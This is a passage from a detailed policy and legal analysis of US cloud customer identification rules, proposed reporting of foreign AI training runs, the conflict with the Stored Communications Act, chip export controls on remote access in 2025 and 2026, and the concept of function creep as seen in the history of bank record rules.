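The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that companies could not tell whether the rule covered them. The definition of IaaS depends on whether customers can run software that is "not predefined", but the department did not define "software" or "predefined". On a broad reading, a blogging platform would have to check everyone who started a blog. The department had also said the rule covered proxy services. These might include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a customer's internet traffic, although a VPN customer chooses little more than the location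 of a server.

The department's low estimate of the cost assumed 25 main providers. The coalition pointed to a Census Bureau category for hosting and data-processing companies, which has more than 17,000 entries. Many of those companies probably do not rent out computing power in the order's sense, but the category is a better match than the telecommunications resellers that the department used for its high estimate.

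The coalition also wanted to know how much checking would be enough. The draft calls for "risk-based" programs but doesn't explain what a provider must do at a given level of risk. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, cautious companies would demand documents from every customer. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

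The coalition's other cost figures are less convincing. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, against the department's estimate of $39. Those reviews took 31 to 210 days, so they presumably went much deeper than checking a passport and a company register. Elsewhere in its comment, the coalition argued that nobody had shown bank rules to be a useful comparison.

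Some of its proposed remedies would have made the identity checks nearly useless against hackers. It proposed exempting all services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses, including the cheap servers that a hacker can rent and abandon. For other services, an American internet address, an American billing address or the customer's own statement would be enough to establish that the customer was American. The Russian officers indicted in 2018 used invented American addresses and could easily have passed such a check.

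The Center for AI Policy had the opposite complaint, that the department would spend too much time reading companies' written procedures and too little finding out whether anyone followed them. It proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of real cases every year. This would be a fairly easy way to check whether a program worked, but it would also send more customer information to the government.

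The definition of a reportable AI model was even vaguer. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought any model able to write code would have "potential capabilities" for hacking, which already covered most of the latest language models. CDT noted that the department had included disinformation and social engineering in the definition, so a model that could only produce text or pictures might count too.

The department planned to solve this later by publishing technical conditions in interpretive rules. The coalition argued that these rules would not really be interpretive and that the public should be able to comment on them. An interpretive rule explains an existing duty, while the technical conditions would determine who had to report. This argument is strong because the draft definition gave companies so little to interpret.

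### What providers can see

The coalition said providers "have no way of knowing" when customers are training an AI model. BSA said providers often limit their own access to customers' data, sometimes because contracts or local laws require it. They would rarely know how a customer protects its model weights or whether the weights had ever been stolen, yet the proposed report would have to include both. USCBC, a business group focused on US-China trade, also said the reporting duty did not match what companies could do.

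The objection is right about the contents of a training run but overstated about its size, which a provider can estimate from the customer's bills. Heim and colleagues add that few of any provider's customers rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, so a provider would not have many customers to examine.

Voci's own proposal shows that the Chamber accepted this. He wanted providers to report any foreign customer who used 10^26 operations on export-controlled advanced chips within a limited period, such as three months. He chose these criteria because they were the only ones providers could normally see. The time limit would spare a customer who reached the total over years of ordinary work, but a developer could avoid a report by stretching a training run to four months.

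BSA preferred to have foreign customers report their own training to the US government. The provider would only confirm that a customer above the threshold had reported. This would get the information from the company that has it and avoid a serious legal problem with the department's plan.

### The conflict with a privacy law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" from giving the government a customer's records unless the government uses the proper legal process, the customer consents or a narrow exception applies. Most cloud providers fit that description.

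The required process depends on the information:

- a subpoena for basic details such as a name, an address and a means of payment
- a court order for most other records about the customer
- a warrant for the contents of communications

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have to send the Commerce Department a foreign developer's basic details, internet addresses and training plans within 15 days, even without a subpoena or court order. CDT thought the department might need a court order to get the log of internet addresses, while BSA listed the log among the details it could get with a subpoena. They agreed that the department could not get the information merely by issuing a rule.

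The best-known version of this objection appears in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024). Richard Salgado had been a Justice Department prosecutor before running Google's responses to law enforcement, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, so both likely knew what investigators need.

Salgado and Litt acknowledged that the AI reports rested on IEEPA, the emergency statute. But IEEPA grants general powers and dates from the 1970s, while the Stored Communications Act is later and deals specifically with customer records. When two laws conflict, courts normally apply the later and more specific one. Congress also wrote an emergency exception into the Stored Communications Act, but it allowed disclosure only where someone's life or physical safety was in danger, and it made no exception for an emergency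 that a president declares.

The department could answer that IEEPA expressly lets the president require reports from "any person". That makes the conflict harder to resolve than it would be if IEEPA did not mention information. Even so, it is hard to see why Congress would have required a subpoena for one suspected criminal's address but let an agency automatically collect the addresses of foreign developers who are not suspected of anything. The department did not discuss the privacy law in its proposal.

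The rule might have avoided the conflict by requiring foreign developers to consent to the reports before renting a large cluster. A court might then have had to decide whether consent required in this way was real. Having customers file the reports themselves, as BSA proposed, looks safer because the act restricts what providers disclose, not what customers say about themselves.

The AI reports introduced this conflict into the proposal. The identity checks don't raise it, because a provider would keep those records until an investigator presented the proper legal process, which CDT accepted was compatible with the act.

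### Whether AI reporting fits the hacking emergency

A second legal objection concerns IEEPA itself. It runs as follows:

1. A president may use IEEPA's powers only against the threat behind a declared emergency, and not "for any other purpose".
2. The emergency that Obama declared in 2015 is about hacking from abroad.
3. Most foreign companies that train AI models on American machines are not hacking anyone or preparing to.
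4. A duty to report all of them therefore serves mainly some other purpose.

Several comments support parts of this argument. BSA's distinction between misuse and legitimate use supports the third step. Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote that the department had clearly explained how hackers exploit lax registration but not how training a model leads to an attack. If officials were worried about other dangers, they should name them.

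The Center for AI Policy supported the rule. In its comment, it wanted providers to report foreigners whose use of cloud services was likely to help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For authority, it cited a separate emergency, declared in Executive Order 12938 over the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That even a supporter relied on this second emergency suggests that the hacking emergency did not cover every dangerous use of AI.

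Allison and Triolo, two consultants on technology policy, thought the government was trying to make hacking harder, stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not legally buy, and watch for wider dangers from advanced AI, all at once. Only the first of these aims falls under the 2015 emergency. They also warned that heavy use of IEEPA could lead to a court challenge that might weaken American sanctions more generally.

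The fourth step does not follow automatically, however. A measure against hacking can be lawful even if it has other benefits and affects many innocent people, as the identity checks also would. But an identity record may help an investigator trace whoever used a particular server in an attack, while a report on a training run helps against hackers only if the model, or the people training it, might be connected to hacking.

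The best reply is therefore the department's own argument that a foreign hacker could train a model to assist or automate attacks. The evidence for this was modest in 2024. CDT cited a Microsoft report that attackers were using language models as another productivity tool, with only "incremental" gains. A critic could reasonably have objected then that the department was regulating a danger that might never develop.

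But CDT also pointed out that widely available coding models could already help people build tools to find and exploit software flaws. The department's reply becomes stronger as models get better at this.

A foreign developer trying to build a good coding assistant could end up with a model that is also useful for breaking into networks. This weakens the third step of the objection for the most capable general models.

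Hackers may not need to train such models themselves, though. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to run. An attacker who only runs a finished model would not trigger a report on training, however much damage the attack did. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought that monitoring how people use finished models on rented machines might be more precise, if it was technically possible.

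Reports would be most useful if a hostile government rented American chips to train its own model without safeguards. Such a government might well use chips at home or in another country instead, but officials would be more likely to notice an attempt on American machines if providers had to report it.

The hacking emergency could probably support requiring reports on the training of powerful general-purpose or code-writing models. It is a poor basis for the rule as drafted, which would automatically cover an enormous weather model solely because of the amount of computing used to train it. The specific guidance Feldgoise and Dohmen requested on which capabilities count would have helped with both the legal and the practical problem.

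The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised two different objections under IEEPA. It argued that the act covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but the rule would in practice regulate Americans renting from American companies, because providers would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones. The department could answer that providers have no other way to find foreign customers, and that the rule stops applying to an account once the provider has established that its owners are American. The coalition also argued that the act excludes informational materials. This objection has some merit for proxy services, which pass information along, but less for rented servers or clusters of AI chips.

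### What the tariff ruling implies

The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, did not settle how closely a measure that IEEPA allows must match the emergency behind it. A company could therefore still challenge the link between AI training and hacking. But the government would have a firmer basis for the reports and the special measures than it had for tariffs, because IEEPA expressly lets a president require information and prohibit transactions.

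The ruling helps the government less on the privacy law. Judges who would not read a power to tax into the word "regulate" may also hesitate to treat IEEPA's general reporting power as permission to bypass a detailed law on customer records.

### What survived the revocation

Four days before he left office, Biden issued another order under the hacking emergency. In his letter to Congress, part of the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), he described a growing threat from ransomware, attacks on critical infrastructure and sanctions evasion, but did not mention AI training. The new order changed the grounds on which the Treasury could freeze hackers' assets. Nothing in the letter suggests that the order altered the cloud checks in the 2021 order.

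Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but left his own 2021 order in force. No later amendment to the 2021 order's rules on identity checks is known. In March 2026, Trump extended the national emergency over hacking until April 2027. The Secretary of Commerce is therefore still under instruction, more than five years after the 2021 order, to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

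The Secretary no longer has an instruction to collect reports on AI training. IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and the department can use only those that a president has passed on. Biden had passed on the power to require AI reports in the order that Trump revoked. The effects on the 2024 proposal differ from clause to clause:

| Proposed clause | Where its mandate came from | Position after the revocation |
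|---|---|---|
| 7.302, identity checks and records | 2021 order | Mandate remains |
| 7.303, checks by foreign resellers | Mainly the 2023 AI order | The 2021 order may support part of it |
| 7.304 and 7.305, certifications and inspections | Both orders | Parts about hacking can stay; parts about AI training have lost their basis |
| 7.306, exemptions for deterring abuse | 2021 order for providers, 2023 AI order for resellers | Mandate remains for providers |
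| 7.307, special measures | 2021 order | Mandate remains |
| 7.308, reports on AI training | 2023 AI order | Mandate gone |

The reseller checks are the hardest to classify. Section 4.2(d) of Biden's order, which explicitly required American providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers, is no longer in force. But Trump's 2021 order had already told the department to set procedures for checking people who lease or sub-lease servers. Someone who rents from a reseller is in effect sub-leasing, so the department could plausibly still require an identity check. Making the reseller do it would be a natural way to meet that requirement, since the reseller is usually the only company that deals with the customer.

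The duty to drop a reseller within 30 days is more doubtful. The department could defend it as a minimum standard for maintaining an account, which Trump's 2021 order also covers. A reseller could reply that the order has a separate procedure for cutting people off, the special measures, which requires formal findings first. A new rule based on the 2021 order alone would be easier to defend if it required the checks and left forced terminations to the special measures.

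The 2021 order cannot support the AI reports in a similar way. It does not require cloud providers to report customers to the government, and its identity checks are meant to deter foreign hackers and help investigators find them. The department might be able to require ordinary identity checks on a foreign AI developer, because the developer is a cloud customer like any other. But it could not use those checks to demand the number of operations in a training run or the developer's plans for protecting its weights.

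When the comment period on the proposal closed in April 2024, Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of the year. No final rule or formal withdrawal of the proposal (RIN 0694-AJ35) is known, and it is unclear whether the department still considers it pending. If there is no final rule, American cloud providers have no duty under either order to verify foreign customers or report their AI training.

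Trump or a later president could restore the AI reports with a new order under the existing hacking emergency, without asking Congress. But a president cannot waive the Stored Communications Act, so the department would still need customers' consent, self-reporting or a change in the law before it could safely make providers send the reports.

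## Customer checks in chip export controls, 2025 and 2026

While the 2024 cloud proposal was still unfinished, the Bureau of Industry and Security began adding customer checks to its separate export controls on advanced AI chips. These checks serve a third purpose, denying computing power to Chinese companies. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but a company in Shanghai can train a model on a chip in a Malaysian data center through remote access. Remote access means using a chip over a network from somewhere other than where it is installed.

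### Why renting a chip was not an export

The bureau's chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the bureau require a license before anyone ships a controlled item out of the United States, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The bureau can act without a presidential declaration of emergency and for national security or foreign policy reasons generally, so it doesn't have to tie each measure to hacking.

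The bureau advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. When a customer rented a chip this way, the chip stayed where it was and the customer received the results of the calculations.

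ECRA is also faster to use. The Commerce Department relied on it to impose its latest chip rule without first consulting the public, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The bureau released that rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The cloud rule has been through two rounds of public comment since 2021 and has still not taken effect.

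Three rules and one bill have dealt with remote access since the start of 2025:

| Instrument | Who checks whom | Test | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Cloud providers check customers training the largest models | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | The provider asks about exporting the model, and seeks a license or warns the customer | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
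| Chip license rule, 15 January 2026 | Chinese chip buyers screen their remote users; exporters report on the screening | Location, headquarters or ultimate parent, plus a bar on military and blacklisted users | A list of users goes to the government; barred users get no access | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | The bill names no one; the Commerce Department could write rules | Any foreign person, if the use could pose a serious risk | The department could require a license | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
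| Remote access rule, 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centers check the data centers' customers | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | No large-scale service without a license | In force |

### The warning sign in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled exports of model weights. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau worried that advanced models could support foreign armies and spies, help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, power cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

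The bureau's "Know Your Customer" guidance already listed red flags that should make an exporter ask questions. The Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, for cloud providers. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, the red flag was a request for IaaS or other computing services to help train a controlled model, when the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside an approved list of countries. The rule controlled closed models whose training met or exceeded the number of operations Biden had set as the threshold for cloud reports in 2023.

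The bureau worried that a foreign customer could train a model on American machines and then send the weights abroad without a license, in which case the provider might have aided the violation. The provider was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. It did not have to collect a passport, keep a log or routinely report the customer to the government.

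A separate clause let companies in approved countries receive advanced chips without individual licenses if they signed a certification. This included a promise not to rent the chips to companies headquartered outside those countries for training controlled models, unless the bureau agreed. A chip buyer in Tokyo would have had to know where its cloud customers were headquartered. This clause resembled the 2026 rules more closely than the warning sign did, because it made the sale of a chip depend on who would later use it remotely.

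No company ever had to comply with the rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

### The license conditions of January 2026

Under Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China and added customer checks as a condition. The rule covers the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse export licenses for these chips, but it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

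Several of the conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely:

- The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to the bureau.
- The exporter must list any intended remote IaaS users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
- No military or military-intelligence user, and no company on the Entity List, may have remote access.
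- If the buyer rents the chips out, it may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

The second condition goes further than the 2021 order. The order would have let providers keep ordinary customers' records until an investigator asked for them, but this condition requires the names to go to the American government before the chips leave the country. A Chinese cloud company's customers are mostly in China, so an accurate list could be very long. It would also soon be out of date, because new customers would keep signing up.

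The rule is much vaguer about how the buyer should identify its customers. It calls for "rigorous" procedures but does not mention identity documents, payment details or connection logs. The exporter has to rely largely on what the buyer says about those customers. The bureau promises to check the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but does not explain how American officials would find out who is using a server in Shenzhen.

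The bureau's paperwork estimate suggests it did not expect exporters to investigate much either. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

The rule also treats a Chinese company's applications differently depending on where the chips are going. The bureau now considers an application for H200s on its merits if they are going to Shanghai, but still presumes it will refuse if they are going to the company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. This left a gap that the bureau had to deal with later in the year, because the subsidiary could rent the chips in Kuala Lumpur even though it could not buy them.

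### A bill to regulate remote access directly

The House of Representatives debated the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, three days before the bureau's rule took effect, and passed it by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports and transfers. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

The bill printed in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Congressman Michael Baumgartner of Washington state told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The printed text contains no such list, so the Secretary could apply the definition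 to a customer from any foreign country.

The bill does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. But its definition includes access that is merely "negligent", and it would extend ECRA's penalties to those who provide unlawful access. If the department then required licenses, a provider that never asked who its customers were would risk penalties. Criminal liability would still require the same state of mind as now.

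The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, called remote access a major loophole in the export controls. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill and complained that Trump had dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

No speaker mentioned Trump's 2021 order or the 2024 cloud proposal. Baumgartner listed automated cyberattacks and tools for offensive hacking among the dangers, but he was concerned that foreigners would use American chips to build or run such tools. The 2021 order was about attacks launched from rented servers.

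### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips bound for a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Iran and North Korea, but China is plainly the main target.

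The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI under an executive order.) The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

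A company selling chips to a data center needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will serve these customers on a large scale. If the data center takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license. A data center that already had them on 19 November must get a license within 90 days to continue serving them, or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the rentals outright.

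Exporters and data centers therefore have to find out who their customers are. The bureau expects "robust due diligence", including on direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, which is a sensible way to catch Chinese subsidiaries abroad. But a firm with Chinese owners could move its head office to Singapore. The ownership check would then matter more, because it might show whether the Singapore office really ran the company.

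Data center operators sometimes have to know what a customer is computing as well as who the customer is. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer can rent as many chips as it likes for this purpose, but not for training a chatbot. Cloud companies told the department in 2024 that they often cannot see what their customers are computing.

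The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Unusually, it exempts chips for American-owned companies there if certain reports are made to the government.

### How much computing is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could choose whichever speed figure suited it.

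The standard server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The conversion is:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This is a small cluster by current standards. Its maximum speed is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than one percent of the speed in Biden's provisional test for cloud reports. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform about 10^25 operations in a year and take more than ten years to reach 10^26. The Diffusion Rule had set a much higher threshold, requiring chip recipients in approved countries to file their certifications with the bureau only at 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

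The low figure makes more sense given that the bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A cluster of 760 chips is too small to train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it can run a finished one for many users. Biden's cloud reports were limited to training, so they would not have covered this use.

TPP measures capacity, not work done, so a customer can stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips for longer. It could also rent 700 from each of several companies. The bureau adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Unrelated providers would presumably not count as linked. Splitting the chips this way seriously hampers training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for running a finished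 model, since each site can have its own copy.

### What the industry objects to

Wiley's lawyers write that the November rule "materially narrows" the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A data center owner could fairly object that it relied on that position when it bought its chips. The rule applies even to owners who had no part in the original export, and a chip that has been in the same data center for two years can now need a license because a new customer is using it.

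The bureau calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the bureau has required a license since November 2023 to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Renting chips gives such a company much the same benefit as buying them, so the bureau's reasoning is convincing as policy. Its legal basis is less secure, because Lawler and Amo both told the House that a new statute was needed to cover remote access. The bureau's best answer is that it has regulated how an exported chip is used, which ECRA already allowed it to do, rather than access as such.

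Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier data center deals with Chinese customers "contestable". Companies that thought those deals were lawful may now worry about penalties. The 90-day period gives existing data centers time to apply for a license, but it does not settle whether the earlier deals were lawful. The firm suggests that companies use the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to challenge the threshold and the method of adding data centers together.

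The other complaint is about cost. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from 5 December. The figure is secondhand and based on barely two weeks of evidence. It also combines delays with cancellations, and some delayed business may return once the bureau starts granting licenses. The same summary gives an estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China anyway, which helps the bureau's case.

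SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more models at home and run them overseas. That fits the threshold, because a finished model is easier to spread across many small clusters than a training run. More training at home is close to what Egan and Heim feared a ban on rentals would cause. Case-by-case licensing could avoid this if the bureau approves some applications. If the bureau routinely refuses them, that would test Egan and Heim's prediction.

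In 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the AI reports to be limited to countries of concern and to chips already under export controls. The bureau's November rule has both limits, but applies them to a duty to turn customers away rather than a duty to report them.

### Whether these checks grew out of the hacking rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security has handled both cloud customer identification and chip export controls. It still lists the 2021 order among its authorities on technology supply chains and describes the order as a plan for know-your-customer requirements. Its officials had been thinking about cloud customers for years when they wrote the January 2026 license conditions, and the 2025 and 2026 rules use the term IaaS, which is central to the 2021 order.

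People outside government had also connected the cloud rule with chip exports early on. Egan and Heim began their 2023 proposal with the rental loophole and suggested addressing it by building on the 2021 order. When the department published its proposal in January 2024, the news article *Eyeing China, US may require clouds to report when foreign actors rent* (2024) presented it as a response to the problem that foreigners could still use export-banned chips through the cloud.

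The documents themselves offer weaker evidence of a common origin. Cleary Gottlieb noted that the bureau issued the 2024 proposal together with its new Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services. The January and November 2026 rules instead direct questions to the Office of Exporter Services. The press release on the November rule does not mention the 2021 order. The January rule names ECRA as its authority, and its longer lists of legal authorities include IEEPA and the emergency over weapons of mass destruction, but not the hacking emergency or the 2021 order.

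The customer tests also differ. The 2021 order counts a company organized in Delaware as a United States person even if its parent is headquartered in Beijing, while the November rule treats that company as Chinese. Tejo, the invented Lisbon company, would have to prove its identity under the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, it could rent a huge cluster without a license unless a company headquartered in China or another listed country took it over. The headquarters test has been in the chip controls since 17 November 2023, ten weeks before the department proposed its cloud rule.

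The bureau also did not need the hacking rule to learn about customer checks, because its own know-your-customer guidance already had 27 red flags before it added one about IaaS. The drafters of the 2024 proposal took their definition of "knowledge" from the export rules, and they may have taken the term "Red Flags" from there too.

There is no shared customer database. No final rule has ever required providers to collect records under the 2021 order, so the bureau had none to reuse. Under the January rule, applicants submit lists of remote users with their license applications. The November rule leaves routine customer checks to exporters and data centers.

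The Diffusion Rule is more closely related to Biden's 2023 AI order. Both set the same limit on training and treat powerful models as dangerous for reasons ranging from weapons to hacking. The order and chip controls may have influenced each other, since the gap in chip controls had already prompted proposals to check AI customers.

The export checks look like a separate project that some of the same officials took up for their own reasons. They would probably exist even if Trump had never signed the 2021 order, because the 2022 chip controls created the rental loophole and Congress was trying to close it without referring to hackers.

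The two projects also cover different machines. The November rule applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that company and report a large enough training run. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require a license for that rental.

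## Function creep and the history of bank customer records

Critics often accuse a government of function creep when it puts a database to a second use, but they seldom explain what is wrong with that. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

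A system's proper activity is roughly what it is supposed to do. An ordinary improvement helps the system do this better, whereas a transformative change gives it a different kind of task. According to Koops, a transformative change is function creep rather than innovation when people have not sufficiently acknowledged that it needs discussion.

Suppose a city installs cameras to count cars. Switching to sharper cameras would improve the system. If the police began using the footage to identify people at a demonstration, and officials called this traffic management, that would be function creep. If the city council instead debated the police use and voted for it, the council would have extended the system openly. The decision might still be bad, but critics would need an objection other than function creep.

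Lawful decisions can add up to function creep. Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish example in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A 1973 act let the authorities tap the phones of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport. It usually applied to no more than three people a year, and two official inquiries in the late 1980s rejected wider powers. In 2007, the government extended preventive surveillance well beyond the people covered by the 1973 act, and cited that act as evidence that the new law was not a significant departure.

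Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays much the same but the limits weaken. In 2008, Sweden barred its police from directing the military's interception of internet cables. The police gained that power in 2013, on condition that they receive no intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation. The government dropped that condition in 2019.

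In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. He argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that calling a new use "creep" accepts somebody's view of what the correct use was. This is a good reason to be skeptical of official statements of purpose. But if every new use counts as creep, the term no longer helps distinguish changes officials debated from those they played down.

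### Layering and other kinds of gradual change

Political scientists have more neutral terms for gradual change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe four types:

- **Displacement:** new rules replace old ones.
- **Layering:** new rules join the old ones, which stay in place.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same, but their effects change because conditions have changed and nobody has updated them.
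- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same, but people exploit their ambiguities to put them to a new use.

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents can block changes to the old rules and those rules leave officials little discretion. European conservatives, for example, could not dismantle public pensions but added voluntary private ones alongside them. Even small additions can together change a system a great deal.

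Layering describes how rules change, while function creep is a criticism of how people handled the change. Only the first term applies if a legislature adds a new layer after years of open debate, but both apply if officials add one while insisting that nothing important has changed.

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any system that has acquired a new purpose:

1. **Was the new purpose foreseeable?** If so, people had a chance to object or ask for limits at the start.
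2. **Did officials adopt it openly?** Publishing the text is not quite enough if officials describe a new purpose as routine.
3. **Did it reuse old data or add new data?** People who gave their details for one reason cannot easily take them back. The European Union's GDPR restricts reuse for purposes incompatible with the original one.
4. **Did safeguards follow?** Officials may add limits along with the new purpose, and may later remove them.
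5. **Did it outlast its reason?** A power granted in a crisis can continue long afterwards.

No single criterion settles whether something is function creep. Foreseeability is an especially awkward one, because if everyone could foresee a new purpose, the drafters could have ruled it out.

### How bank records acquired new purposes

The American rules on bank records are more than fifty years old, and Congress has added to them several times:

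| Law | Stated or evident purpose | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act, 1970 | Help with "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations" | Reports on large cash transactions and foreign accounts; transaction records |
| Money Laundering Control Act, 1986 | Punish people who disguise the proceeds of crime | A separate crime of money laundering; a ban on splitting up transactions to avoid reports |
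| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Fight international money laundering and terrorist financing | Customer identification, special measures, more information sharing |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act, 2020 | Also track criminal money and assess risks to banks | Broader statutory purposes; reviews of the reporting rules |

The Bank Secrecy Act reduced bank secrecy because Congress was worried about tax evaders and organized criminals who used secret foreign accounts. In 1972, the Treasury decided that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The bank must report the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, whether or not it suspects a crime.

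Before 1986, prosecutors could charge people with breaking the reporting rules or with the underlying crime, but not with a federal offense of money laundering. The new act created that offense, and the cash reports became useful evidence. From 1987, banks also had to add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, so several smaller deposits could trigger a report. In the 1990s, the government added a standard suspicious activity report, which a bank files when a transaction suggests a crime.

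The 1986 change is closer to layering, since the old reporting duties stayed in place and the new law gave investigators more reason to use them. It is hard to call it function creep because the 1970 act already covered criminal investigations in general and Congress created the new offense openly.

In December 1998, bank regulators proposed "know your customer" rules that would have required banks to check customers' identities, learn where their money came from and watch for unusual transactions. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999 after receiving more than 200,000 comments, most of them hostile. Congress then required identity checks in the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

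Identity checks were therefore foreseeable, and Congress adopted them openly, though with little time for debate. They also required banks to keep new information. But the same act added intelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the older reports. Agencies could now use a 1990s report on a cash deposit for a purpose the 1970 act had not mentioned. That reuse is closer to function creep than the identity checks are.

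After the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers had no constitutional privacy right in their bank's records, Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. To get a customer's records, federal agencies generally needed a formal request, such as a subpoena, and usually had to notify the customer. But Congress exempted reports that banks were legally required to file, so the act did little to protect the information in them.

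In 2001, Congress also created a fast procedure, available from October 2004, for ending the PATRIOT Act's banking provisions. It repealed the procedure in December 2004 but kept the provisions, which fits Naarttijärvi's idea of a safeguard rollback.

### How many reports there are and who uses them

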